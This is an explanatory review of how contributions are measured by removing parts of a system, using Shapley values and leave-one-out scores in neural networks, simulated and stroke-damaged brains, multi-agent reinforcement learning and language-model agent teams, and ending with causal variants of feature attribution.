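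Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic reduced accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing the top expert alone did about as much damage, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking was a good rough guide to which experts the model could spare, but it was less reliable in detail. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, while removing the lowest five reduced it by 4 per cent on average. Disabling experts one at a time would also have found the top expert, because removing it alone does so much damage. Disabling several together is more useful when experts can stand in for one another.

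Dixit and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and found that the training method affected how evenly the neurons contributed. When training penalised large connection weights, a few neurons accounted for nearly all of the network's performance. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced the accuracy of these networks to chance, while networks trained without the penalty still got half of the digits right.

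### Quiet units with large contributions

Joint lesions take thousands of runs. The size of a neuron's connection weights is easier to check, and programmers often use it to decide which neurons to delete. In networks that Dixit and colleagues trained without the penalty, and that had just enough neurons for the task, weight size had almost no correlation with contribution. The correlation was higher in larger networks and in those trained with the penalty.

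Another candidate is activity, which brain researchers can record without damaging anything. Fakhar and colleagues (2024) examined when activity reveals contribution. If a neuron only adds up its inputs, each input contributes its own activity. But artificial neurons usually pass the sum through a curve that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which never exceeds 1. An input of 1 then contributes tanh(1), or 0.76, if it is the only input. If there is another input of 3, the first input's activity stays the same but its Shapley value falls to 0.38, because the other input alone brings the output close to its maximum.

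Fakhar and colleagues then trained a network of 36 units to continue a chaotic series of numbers, and calculated each unit's contribution to the output at every time step. Unit 32 made a large contribution even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, so a unit with a large weight can contribute a lot even when its activity is small. The unit with the largest weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight did the opposite. The pattern was the same in 50 repetitions with different random starting points.

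Anyone who can see the output weights would expect some of this. But the units also influence one another, so silencing one changes what the others do in ways the output weights alone don't show. In a brain, researchers usually know much less about what happens to a signal after they record it.

### Hubs in a simulated brain

The results were more orderly in the simulated human brain that Fakhar and colleagues studied in 2025 using about 7 billion combinations of virtual lesions. The most influential regions were hubs that are densely connected to one another, a group known as a rich club. They include the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, both on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres. Some of these hubs strongly influence distant regions despite weak direct connections, because their signals also travel along many indirect routes.

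Fakhar and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced their simple linear equations with two more complicated models of how a region responds to its inputs. This suggests that the pattern comes mainly from the map of connections. But influence in this study means an effect on the simulated activity of other regions, and a region could be essential for speech without having much effect on the rest of the brain. The map also contained no negative connections, so no region could directly suppress another, and the kind of rivalry that froze the Space Invaders player could not arise.

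### Strokes don't follow an experimental design

Researchers who study patients can't choose which brain regions are damaged. A stroke usually damages the area that a blocked artery supplies, so regions that share an artery tend to be damaged together. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that testing one small part of the brain at a time can therefore assign a function to the wrong place. *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (Nachev, 2014) stresses that this can happen even when a function depends on a single region, because the error comes from the pattern of the lesions.

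In an invented example of this error, regions X and Y share an artery, but only X is needed to move the left arm. Of 100 patients, 40 have damage to both regions, 5 only to X, 5 only to Y, and 50 to neither. All the patients with damage to X have a weak left arm, and none of the others do. Of the 45 patients with damage to Y, 40 (89 per cent) have a weak arm, compared with 5 of the other 55 (9 per cent). Y therefore appears crucial to moving the arm, although it plays no part in it.

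The ten patients with damage to only one of the regions show whether the arm depends on X, on Y or on both. Without them, the records would fit all three possibilities equally well. Calculating Shapley values wouldn't help, because someone would first have to supply the worth of the coalitions with only X or only Y intact.

Researchers fill in such gaps with predictions. In a 2016 study, Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, giving 256 possible combinations of damaged and intact regions, but they had only 77 patients for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right. They trained a statistical model on these patients, used it to predict a score for every combination, and calculated Shapley values from the predictions.

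To find out whether this works, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used the real lesions of 581 stroke patients but simulated the deficits. They divided the brain into 41 areas, chose one or two that a simulated function would depend on, and calculated how each patient would perform. They then tested whether four methods could identify the chosen areas. Two methods assessed each area separately, one by correlating damage with performance and the other by comparing patients with and without damage there. The other two considered all areas jointly. One measured how much worse a predictive model became without information about an area, and the other was multi-perturbation Shapley analysis.

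The table gives the percentage of areas that each method classified correctly as involved or not involved:

| Invented function | Correlation | Damaged or intact | Predictive model | Shapley analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One area, works or fails | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, works by degrees | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas, both needed, work or fail | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, both needed, work by degrees | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
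| Two areas, average of both, work by degrees | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

In all five cases, every method found the right areas, and its only errors were including wrong ones as well. Adjusting for lesion size improved the second method from 48 to 71 per cent in the first case, still far behind the joint methods.

These results support joint analysis, but they are weaker evidence for the Shapley value in particular, since the predictive model did about as well without it. They also somewhat overstate the accuracy of both joint methods, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained each one in two or three ways and kept the most accurate result, which is possible only when the right answer is known. Both methods did much worse when two areas could work partially, which is probably closer to a real brain than a function that is either perfect or absent.

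In *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, a commentary on that study, Sperber and Umarova (2024) tested whether success with invented deficits carries over to real ones. They applied lasso regression, which considers regions jointly and looks for a small set of predictors, to data from 180 stroke patients. When they invented a deficit that depended on one region, the method found that region almost perfectly, but when they used the patients' actual scores for attention and visuoconstructive ability, the regions it picked changed drastically from one random sample of 120 patients to another. They argue that considering regions jointly does not make observational data experimental. If several regions are nearly always damaged together, each predicts the deficit, so a method can pick the wrong one and still predict just as well.

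A much larger simulation study, *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026), also had mixed results. It included 384,780 analyses using the lesions of 959 patients. The joint method's maps matched the true location better overall, but the separate tests were more likely to hit it and covered more of it. The joint method was not a Shapley method, so this doesn't overturn the 2024 results, but it counts against the idea that joint methods are always better.

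### Weakness in the left arm and leg

Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, applied multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to a real deficit whose anatomy is well known. They examined 272 patients about six months after a stroke and divided the brain into 150 regions and nerve tracts, plus one leftover region for the rest of the brain. Because no group of patients could cover all 2¹⁵¹ combinations of damage, they sampled 1,000 orders of the regions and used a trained model to predict the result for each combination. They then dropped the regions that contributed least and repeated the analysis until the leftover region no longer made a significant contribution.

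Three structures remained: the corticospinal tract, the internal capsule, and a tract that leads towards the cerebellum. All three are in the right hemisphere, which controls the left side of the body. The first two were expected, because the corticospinal tract carries commands for movement from the brain to the spinal cord and passes through the internal capsule. Because they overlap, a stroke often damages both, and their damage was strongly correlated in these patients. The analysis scored them separately, though the data contain little information about the effects of damage to only one. Toba and colleagues acknowledge that correlated damage might also explain the result for the third tract, and that it can bias the predictions on which the Shapley values depend.

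The model was correct in 95 per cent of cases about whether a patient had weakness on the left side. Only 30 of the 272 patients had such weakness, so predicting normal strength for everyone would already have been correct 89 per cent of the time.

The primary motor cortex, where many of the commands for movement originate, was missing from the list. One possible reason is that only ten patients had lesions in the part of the brain that included it. Another is that patients often recover from damage confined to the motor cortex, and their arms and legs score as normal by six months. In that case, the motor cortex would score low because the brain had had time to adapt, and a test on the day of the stroke might have put it near the top.

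The Space Invaders network could not adapt to its lesions, because Fakhar and Hilgetag kept its connection weights fixed throughout. Their lesions were real interventions, and they establish what that network does when parts are missing and the rest carries on as before. The lesions in the simulated brain establish the same for a model. Living brains can start to reorganise quickly. *Rapid short-term reorganization in the language network* (2017) reports that disrupting a region that processes word meanings in healthy people increased activity in neighbouring areas that process word sounds. Teams adapt too. The report-writing team would lose 30 points on the day C left, but perhaps only 10 a month later, once A and B had learned to review each other's drafts.

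## What counts as removing an agent from a team?

The worth of a smaller team depends on what takes the place of the missing members. There are several ways for the report-writing team to do without its reviewer, C, and each gives C a different score:

| What happens when C is absent | C's leave-one-out score | C's Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts go to the client without a review | 30 | 20 |
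| Drafts wait in C's inbox and never reach the client | 90 | 60 |
| Another reviewer takes over, who adds 25 points instead of 30 | 5 | 3.3 |

C does the same work in all three cases. The removal protocol is the rule for what replaces an absent agent. Each protocol gives a different value function, so C has no definite score until someone chooses a protocol. The first row matters to a manager who might drop the review step, the second to a manager who worries that C will fall ill without warning, and the third to one who could hire someone else.

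### Default actions and average actions

Engineers had already met this problem in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. If a whole team receives one reward, an agent can't tell whether its own action helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's solution, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead:

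D = r(all agents' actions) − r(the same actions, but with this agent's default action)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent chose to do. If the other agents' actions stay the same, a choice that raises D therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount. This is true for any default, but the size of D depends on which default the engineer picks. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the right default is often unclear, and that computing the second term usually takes extra simulations.

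COMA compares the agent's action with an average instead of a default action. A neural network predicts the team's future reward for each action the agent could have taken, and COMA averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability that the agent would take that action. Suppose a robot pushes a crate with a probability of 0.5, waits with a probability of 0.3 and pulls with a probability of 0.2, and the predicted rewards are 10, 4 and 1. The average is 6.4, so the robot gets a credit of 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 for pushing. With waiting as the default action, it would get 10 − 4 = 6.

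If the robot learns to push every time, the average rises to 10 and its credit falls to zero, even though the team would still lose 6 points if the robot waited. That is fine for training, because the robot has nothing more to learn here. COMA trained teams of units in the computer game StarCraft better than similar methods did. But its credits measure whether an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour, not how much the team needs the agent.

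Averaging is also harder when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to searching for a good default action.

Other researchers used the Shapley value, which requires predictions for many coalitions. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) reports that it is difficult and unstable to learn separate predictions for a coalition with and without an agent, so it trains a network to predict the difference directly. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes the instability as notorious, and trains the credits to satisfy Shapley's axioms instead of calculating the credits from coalitions. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), the players are single actions, and an action counts as absent when a different one replaces it.

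*Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) tested ways to simulate the absence of trained agents. The absent agent could do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of a randomly chosen teammate. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) later summarized the results, reporting that doing nothing gave the closest match to the true Shapley values. But an agent that does nothing is still present and can affect the team. For example, a robot that stands still in a warehouse aisle can block the others, and the team might do better if someone took it away.

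Mahjoub and colleagues used the same stand-in to build a measure that needs less computation. They paused each agent for one time step, recorded how much the team's reward fell in that step, and averaged the drops over many steps. In a simulated warehouse and a foraging game, these averages were strongly correlated with Shapley values. However, pausing a robot for one step shows only its effect on that step's reward. In the warehouse, where the team earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf, a robot that cleared the way earlier would get no credit for it.

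### Four protocols for language-model teams

Agents that run on language models are easier to take out, since an engineer can simply delete one and run the rest. They are also easy to alter. Lu and colleagues compared four protocols:

- Deletion: the agent is gone, and the others carry on without it.
- Imagined absence: a language model estimates how the team would have done without the agent, and nobody reruns the team.
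- Replacement: the agent keeps its role, instructions and tools but runs on a different model.
- Prompt improvement: the agent keeps its model but gets better instructions, which an optimisation program has written.

The last two change an agent instead of removing it, but the same mathematics applies. Yang, Huang and colleagues also use replacement in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*. Their players are model upgrades for parts of a workflow, such as planning or reasoning, and the Shapley values help decide which parts should get a better model.

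Lu and colleagues' scores measure what a change does to the team's result, so a positive score means the change helps. For deletion, this reverses the usual sign. If drafts go to the client without a review when C is absent, C has a leave-one-out score of −30 and a Shapley value of −20. A high deletion score means that the team might be better off without the agent.

They ran their main tests on teams of agents that all used the same model, GPT-5.4, with four kinds of tasks:

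| Benchmark | Tasks | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlanCraft | making items in a game based on Minecraft | 5 |
| WorkBench | office jobs such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records | 5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | research questions to answer from about 100,000 documents | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming problems | 4 |

Lu and colleagues organised each team in four ways. In an independent team, every worker attempts the whole task alone, and the team submits the first successful attempt. In a decentralised team, the workers share their findings with one another after each round. A centralised team adds an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task, sends comments to the workers and writes the final answer. The workers in a centralised team can't contact each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers talk to each other. They calculated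 the scores from 100 tasks per benchmark, then used 200 other tasks to test what happened when they acted on the scores.

Deleting an agent lowered success on average across coalitions for 73 of the 80 agents, counting each role in each kind of team as a separate agent. But when Lu and colleagues deleted the agent with the highest leave-one-out score, success stayed the same or improved in 12 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and team structure. On WorkBench, success rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the team used 26.5 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that language models process and users pay for. These results are compatible, because an agent can help a small team but hinder a full one.

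### Asking a model to imagine the absence

Imagined absence is popular because it is cheap. Running every coalition on PlanCraft cost an average of $264 for each team structure, while asking a language model about them cost about $7. But in 30 to 52 per cent of PlanCraft cases, the model was wrong about whether the smaller team would succeed. Most of these errors were predictions of success for teams that failed.

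A more capable model did not fix this, as GPT-5.4 overestimated the smaller teams more than GPT-5-mini did. Lu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5-mini a detailed scoring guide, asking it to criticise and revise its answers, and taking a majority vote of three answers, but none of these methods helped consistently. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, coalitions succeeded only 11 to 15 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5-mini with these methods overestimated their success rate by 43 to 47 percentage points.

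The model's ranking of coalitions was often better than its estimates. In centralised PlanCraft teams, the correlation with the real ranking was between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model. That is respectable, because when Lu and colleagues repeated the real deletions, the correlation between one set of results and the next was only 0.76 to 0.86. But in hybrid PlanCraft teams, the model's correlation with the real ranking was close to zero. In independent teams on BrowseComp-Plus, it was about −0.75, which means the model tended to rank the worse coalitions higher.

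Imagined absence worked best in independent teams on LiveCodeBench. Only the Coder can write programs there, and the models correctly predicted that a team without one would nearly always fail, though an engineer could probably have predicted this without a language model.

### Deleting a coordinator

In every team with an orchestrator, deleting the orchestrator did more damage than deleting any worker. Its Shapley value for deletion ranged from −16 to −34 percentage points. When Lu and colleagues kept the role but assigned it to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, the values ranged from −4 to +3.

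Deleting the orchestrator removes whatever skill it has in planning and judging the workers' findings. It also removes the only agent that writes the final answer and, in a centralised team, the only channel between the workers. Some teams can't run without their coordinator, and researchers commonly give coalitions that lack it a worth of zero. The coordinator then gets credit for everything that has to pass through it, just as C's score triples if the drafts get stuck in C's inbox.

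Replacing an agent leaves the channels in place, so it mostly measures the agent's skill. The results suggest that these teams needed an orchestrator but didn't particularly need GPT-5.4 in that role. The deletion scores would mislead someone deciding which agent should run on the most expensive model, but they are appropriate for planning for server failures.

The effect of a replacement also depends on the substitute. In further tests with weaker teams and weaker substitutes, performance held up longer when the orchestrator kept its original model. One substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent.

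The similarly titled *Agent That Matters* found the same kind of concentration in MetaGPT, a system whose agents take on roles in a software company. It tested MetaGPT on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The Product Manager was a dominant veto player (in game theory, a member without whom a coalition achieves nothing). The QA Engineer, which checks the code, made little difference or did harm.

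In MetaGPT, the Product Manager turns a request into a list of requirements that the other agents work from. But each of these problems already comes with a few lines describing what the program should do. The Product Manager's high score therefore probably reflects its place at the start of the process more than the difficulty of its work. *Agent That Matters* found, as Lu and colleagues did, that imagining an agent's absence was a poor substitute for actually deleting the agent. It also found that imagining the absence used significantly more tokens, so this method may not even save tokens.

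### When the cheap score is good enough

Lu and colleagues also compared leave-one-out scores with Shapley values under the same protocol. The two produced fairly similar rankings of agents, with an average correlation between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the protocol. Computing leave-one-out scores took between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens. When they used each ranking to decide which agents to change first, the success rate was only 0.4 percentage points higher on average with the Shapley ranking. *Agent That Matters* likewise found leave-one-out scores to be a reliable proxy for Shapley and Banzhaf values in hierarchical teams.

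Part of the agreement between the two methods comes from indispensable agents. If every coalition without the orchestrator does badly, both put the orchestrator at the same end of the ranking. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by an average of 0.11.

The agreement was much weaker on WorkBench, where two of the five workers had the same role, handling customer records and email. Under deletion, the correlation was 0.50 in the independent team and 0.10 in the decentralised team. Like the two writers in the report-writing team, either of these workers could cover for the other, so deleting just one had little effect on the team's performance. In these teams, most workers had leave-one-out scores near zero, while their Shapley values also reflected what they added to smaller teams.

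An engineer who plans to delete several workers needs to know whether two of them share a role, but can find this out more directly by testing the team with both removed.

### Choosing which agent to improve

An agent can be essential to a team without being the one most worth improving. Deleting the Coder from a LiveCodeBench team without an orchestrator had a Shapley value of −62 or −64 percentage points, by far the largest loss for any worker. Better instructions for the Coder added only 2 or 3 points.

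This matters because an earlier method, CG-OPO, uses deletion to choose which agents should get better prompts. Lu and colleagues compared it with scores that measure the effect of the better prompts themselves. They had an optimisation program write a new prompt for every agent, then chose one agent per team to receive its new prompt. Averaged over the benchmarks and team structures, the results were:

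| How they chose the agent | Success with one new prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley values for deletion (CG-OPO) | 44.2% |
| Leave-one-out scores for the new prompts | 48.0% |
| Shapley values for the new prompts | 49.1% |

The matching protocol therefore gained about 4 or 5 points, and averaging over all the coalitions gained only about 1 more. The comparison somewhat favours the matching scores, because an engineer who is still deciding where to start writing can't calculate them until the new prompts exist.

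Giving new prompts to only some of the agents sometimes worked better than giving them to all. On PlanCraft, the team succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time with new prompts for three agents and 41.5 per cent with new prompts for everyone, and the smaller change also used 25 per cent fewer tokens.

An agent's score also depends on which result is measured. In MDTeamGPT, the medical team mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the effect on two sets of questions, one about diagnosis and treatment and the other about medical ethics. The two sets ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception to this pattern, because replacing its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics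 score by 8.

The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so each question was worth 1 point, and parts of that ranking may be due to chance. The ethics ranking was still useful. Replacing the three agents whose original models seemed to harm ethics most, while adding little to accuracy, raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing accuracy. Deleting three agents instead lowered it by 4.6 points. This suggests that the roles were worth keeping and that the models filling them were the problem.

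### Scores from a single transcript

All of these protocols except imagined absence require reruns, which take a lot of computation and give unstable results. If one agent is missing, the others receive different messages and write different replies, and some of the change in the result is random. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a Semantic Shapley Value, which avoids reruns by using only the transcript of one completed job.

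One of their examples is a team of four that works from a patient's medical record. A picks out the patient's details and symptoms. B uses these to diagnose a heart attack, and also halves the dose of a blood thinner because the patient weighs only 50 kg. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record. D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The answer earns 10 points for the diagnosis and 20 for the prescription. The method then works as follows:

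1. List the items in the final answer that earned points.
2. Have a language model trace each item back through the transcript, identifying which statements were new, which repeated earlier ones, and which combined or built on earlier ones.
3. Find the smallest groups of agents whose steps are enough to produce each item. For the diagnosis, these are A with B, or C alone. For the prescription, the only such group is A, B and D, because the dose depends on A and B even if the diagnosis comes from C.
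4. Let a coalition's worth be the total points for the items it can produce, and calculate ordinary Shapley values.

C gets 6.67 of the 10 points for the diagnosis, and A and B get 1.67 each. A, B and D get 6.67 each for the prescription. In total, A and B have 8.33 points each, and C and D have 6.67 each.

This method also has a removal protocol, but it removes an agent only from the transcript, deleting that agent's steps and leaving everyone else's as they were. In a real run without B, D might notice that the dose was missing and work it out. The method would also give no credit to a backup who never had to act, such as a second writer who would have produced a draft if the first had failed, because that readiness doesn't appear in the transcript.

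Jiang and colleagues prove that their score equals the ordinary Shapley value when the result depends only on which agents take part, the transcript shows everything relevant, and the order of messages does not matter. They first tested the method on a team built to meet these conditions, in which three agents worked separately on medical questions and the system merged their answers. The table compares three methods with exact Shapley values on 50 cases. The error is the total difference across the three agents, in points.

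| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Error | Model calls per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.81 | 6.6 | 14 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.58 | 15.1 | 55 |
| Asking a language model for each agent's share | 0.48 | 12.9 | 14 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 96 |

The Semantic Shapley Value came closest to the exact values, with about a seventh of the computation. With four agents, its correlation fell to 0.67, but the reduction in computation was larger, from 207 calls to 14. Leave-one-out scores measure something else, so their low correlation is not really a failure.

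The exact values are uncertain because a language model judged which items each coalition's answer satisfied. In a sample of 15 cases, three repeated judgements differed on 5 per cent of items for the full team, and on 22 per cent of items for at least one coalition. Jiang and colleagues left such items out of the main comparison, which probably makes the results look better than they would in ordinary use.

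The method also depends on a language model correctly tracing statements to their sources. To check this, Jiang and colleagues selected 160 of the links the model had found, deleted the source statements, and reran only the agent that had used them. The later statement appeared 96 per cent of the time with its sources in place, but only 2 per cent of the time without them. By the researchers' criteria, 149 of the 160 links were genuine. This is good evidence that most of the links the model finds are real, but it doesn't show how many links the model misses. Different models often disagreed about the links but produced similar rankings of agents, which had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with those from a reference model.

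### Low scores and large losses

Jiang and colleagues then tested teams whose agents depend on one another. They built four teams of five agents, one each for summarising meetings, calculating with figures from tables and text, applying legal rules, and answering medical safety questions. They inserted false statements into each agent's work, or removed the agent and reran the team, and compared the drop in the team's score with the agent's Semantic Shapley Value. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for moderate or severe errors, 0.81 for removal, and 0.61 for mild errors, which often didn't change the score.

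These correlations look high, but each is a ranking of only five agents. One of the five, E, did nothing except pass the text along, so it was easy to rank. The results for the medical safety team show how much a fairly high correlation can hide. Each column gives an agent's percentage of the total:

| Agent's job | Semantic Shapley Value | Loss from severe errors | Loss from removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
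| A: facts of the case | 39.2 | 33.4 | 15.2 |
| B: format and limits of remote advice | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| C: risk assessment | 38.4 | 34.6 | 5.2 |
| D: next steps and safety advice | 22.4 | 31.6 | 78.3 |
| E: passes the text along | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

D ranks third by Semantic Shapley Value, but removing D did far more damage than removing any other agent. This is probably because the remaining agents could reconstruct much of what A or C would have said, but none replaced D's advice. A and C accounted for much larger shares of the loss from severe errors, perhaps because later agents relied on their false statements instead of filling a gap.

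The scores and the losses diverged even more when Jiang and colleagues gave agents deliberately disruptive instructions. In a team that worked as a chain, sabotaging almost any agent caused a large loss, whatever its Semantic Shapley Value. In another team, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent, F, merged and formatted their answers. F had a very low value because it added almost no content of its own, but sabotaging it could ruin the whole answer. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between an agent's capability (the content it contributes) and its privilege (its control over the result). An engineer deciding which agents to protect from tampering would need to test the team with a saboteur in each agent's place, and F would rank near the top in that test.

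## Can contributions be worked out from records, without an experiment?

We can't work out what an agent contributes from records alone. We also need to know why it worked on some jobs and not others. This is inconvenient because nearly every team keeps logs but few run experiments.

Suppose a worker, W, handles every job that comes in, and a helper, H, joins W on some of them. Nothing succeeds without W. Half of the jobs are easy and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The other half are hard and succeed 30 per cent of the time. H makes no difference to either rate, but the manager sends H to 80 per cent of the easy jobs and only 20 per cent of the hard ones. For every 100 jobs, the log will show something like this:

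| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W with H | 40 | 10 | 36 + 3 = 39 | 78% |
| W without H | 10 | 40 | 9 + 12 = 21 | 42% |

If an analyst uses these rates as the coalitions' worths, v(W) is 0.42, v(W, H) is 0.78 and v(H) is 0. H's Shapley value is then half of 0.78 − 0.42, or 0.18, and W's is 0.60. But if the manager sent H to every job, or to none, the success rate would be 60 per cent either way. When v(W) and v(W, H) are both 0.60, W's Shapley value is still 0.60 but H's is 0. A longer log wouldn't correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of 0.18 more precise.

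If the log also records how hard each job was, the analyst can compare jobs of the same difficulty. Easy jobs succeed 90 per cent of the time with or without H, and hard jobs 30 per cent. Weighting the two rates by how common each kind of job is gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 for both coalitions. This works only because H worked on some jobs of each kind and missed some of each kind. When the manager sent the reviewer, C, to every hard job and no easy ones, there were no jobs of the same difficulty to compare with and without C.

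If nobody recorded the difficulty, the same log could also have come from a team in which all the jobs are alike and H raises the success rate from 42 to 78 per cent. H's true Shapley value in that team would be 0.18. No statistical method can determine from the log alone which of the two teams produced it.

### Conditional, marginal and interventional

Most of the research on this problem is about explaining predictions, where the players are the input features of a model, as in SHAP. A model can't usually run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place. There are three main ways to define the worth of a coalition S of features:

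- The conditional value function is the model's average prediction among cases where the features in S happen to have the values in question, written E[f | S].
- The marginal value function fixes the features in S and draws the other features from the whole dataset, ignoring any connection between the two groups.
- The interventional value function is the average prediction after someone sets the features in S from outside, written E[f | do(S)]. Anything that depends on those features changes with them.

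A small example shows how they differ. A bike-hire shop has a program that predicts a busy day (1) if it is warm and a quiet day (0) if it is cold. The program also receives the season but ignores it. Suppose every summer day is warm, every winter day is cold, and the data contain equally many of each, so the average prediction is 1/2. On a summer day the prediction is 1, which is 1/2 above the average, and that 1/2 has to be divided between season and temperature.

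Under the conditional value function, knowing that it is summer raises the prediction from 1/2 to 1, because all the summer days in the data are warm. Knowing the temperature does the same. Each feature adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 1/4. Under the marginal value function, fixing the season while drawing the temperature from all days leaves the average prediction at 1/2, so the season gets 0 and the temperature gets 1/2.

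Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same arithmetic to argue against the conditional value function, since it gives credit to a feature that the program never uses. SHAP was originally justified with the conditional function, and its designers used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right one to use. They distinguish the features of the world from the inputs of the program. Typing "summer" into the program doesn't change what is in the temperature box, so for a program's inputs the interventional value function is the same as the marginal one.

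The drawback of the marginal version is that it runs the program on cases that never occur, such as freezing summer days. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe how someone could exploit this with a model that relies entirely on race for real people but behaves differently on impossible combinations of features, so that race gets no credit. They propose intervening on the features but counting only the realistic combinations that result.

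*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. The researchers trained a model on loan records to predict who would default, then changed up to ten of each applicant's features to the average value, starting with those that the Shapley values ranked highest. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more, because the conditional ranking included features that the model hardly used. The marginal ranking is therefore more useful to someone who wants the bank's model to approve a loan, but this result doesn't show that the changes would make applicants more likely to repay.

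The conditional version did better in their other test. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to use one gene from a group that varied together and leave out the rest. Conditional values gave some credit to the genes left out, and so identified more of the 40. That is useful for drawing up a list of genes to test, but conditional values also give credit to genes that have no effect on the response, if they vary with a gene the model uses.

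Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the compromise and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound. With two features, the conditional approach averages the answers under two opposite assumptions, that the first feature drives the second and that the second drives the first. In the bike shop, we can give the season the full 1/2 if it drives the temperature, whereas the temperature would get the full 1/2 if it drove the season. The conditional approach gives each feature 1/4, halfway between these answers, even though the temperature doesn't drive the season.

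### Adding what we know about causes

If we do know that the seasons drive the weather, we can use this in the calculation. Frye and colleagues do so by dropping the symmetry axiom. They average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, and they still use the conditional value function. In the bike shop, the season has to come first and gets all the credit.

One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the assumed causal order, age, sex, race and native country came before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. This is because sex predicts many of the later features, including occupation and working hours, and ordinary Shapley values split the credit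 between sex and those features. An analyst needs to know only part of the causal order to use the method.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) keep all the orders but use the interventional value function. They imagine changing the feature in the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues change only the number in the program. Changing winter to summer would warm the weather and raise the prediction, so the season gets some credit even though the program ignores it. They call the season's influence through the weather an indirect effect.

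Suppose a hotel has a program that predicts every room will be taken in summer and ignores the temperature. The data on season and temperature are the same as before.

| Method | Bikes: season | Bikes: temperature | Hotel: season | Hotel: temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric (Frye) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
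| Causal (Heskes) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both programs have the same conditional values, but their causal values differ because heating the street wouldn't change the season, and so wouldn't change the hotel's prediction.

Heskes and colleagues point out that asymmetric values can still mistake a confounder for a cause. If obesity and sleep apnoea have a common genetic cause and neither affects the other, there is no causal order to impose, so the method goes back to splitting the credit by association. Asymmetric values can also change for no good reason. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, each gets 1/4 when the light is on. If the analyst declares that the lower switch comes before the upper one, the lower switch gets 0 and the upper one gets 1/2, even if neither influences the other.

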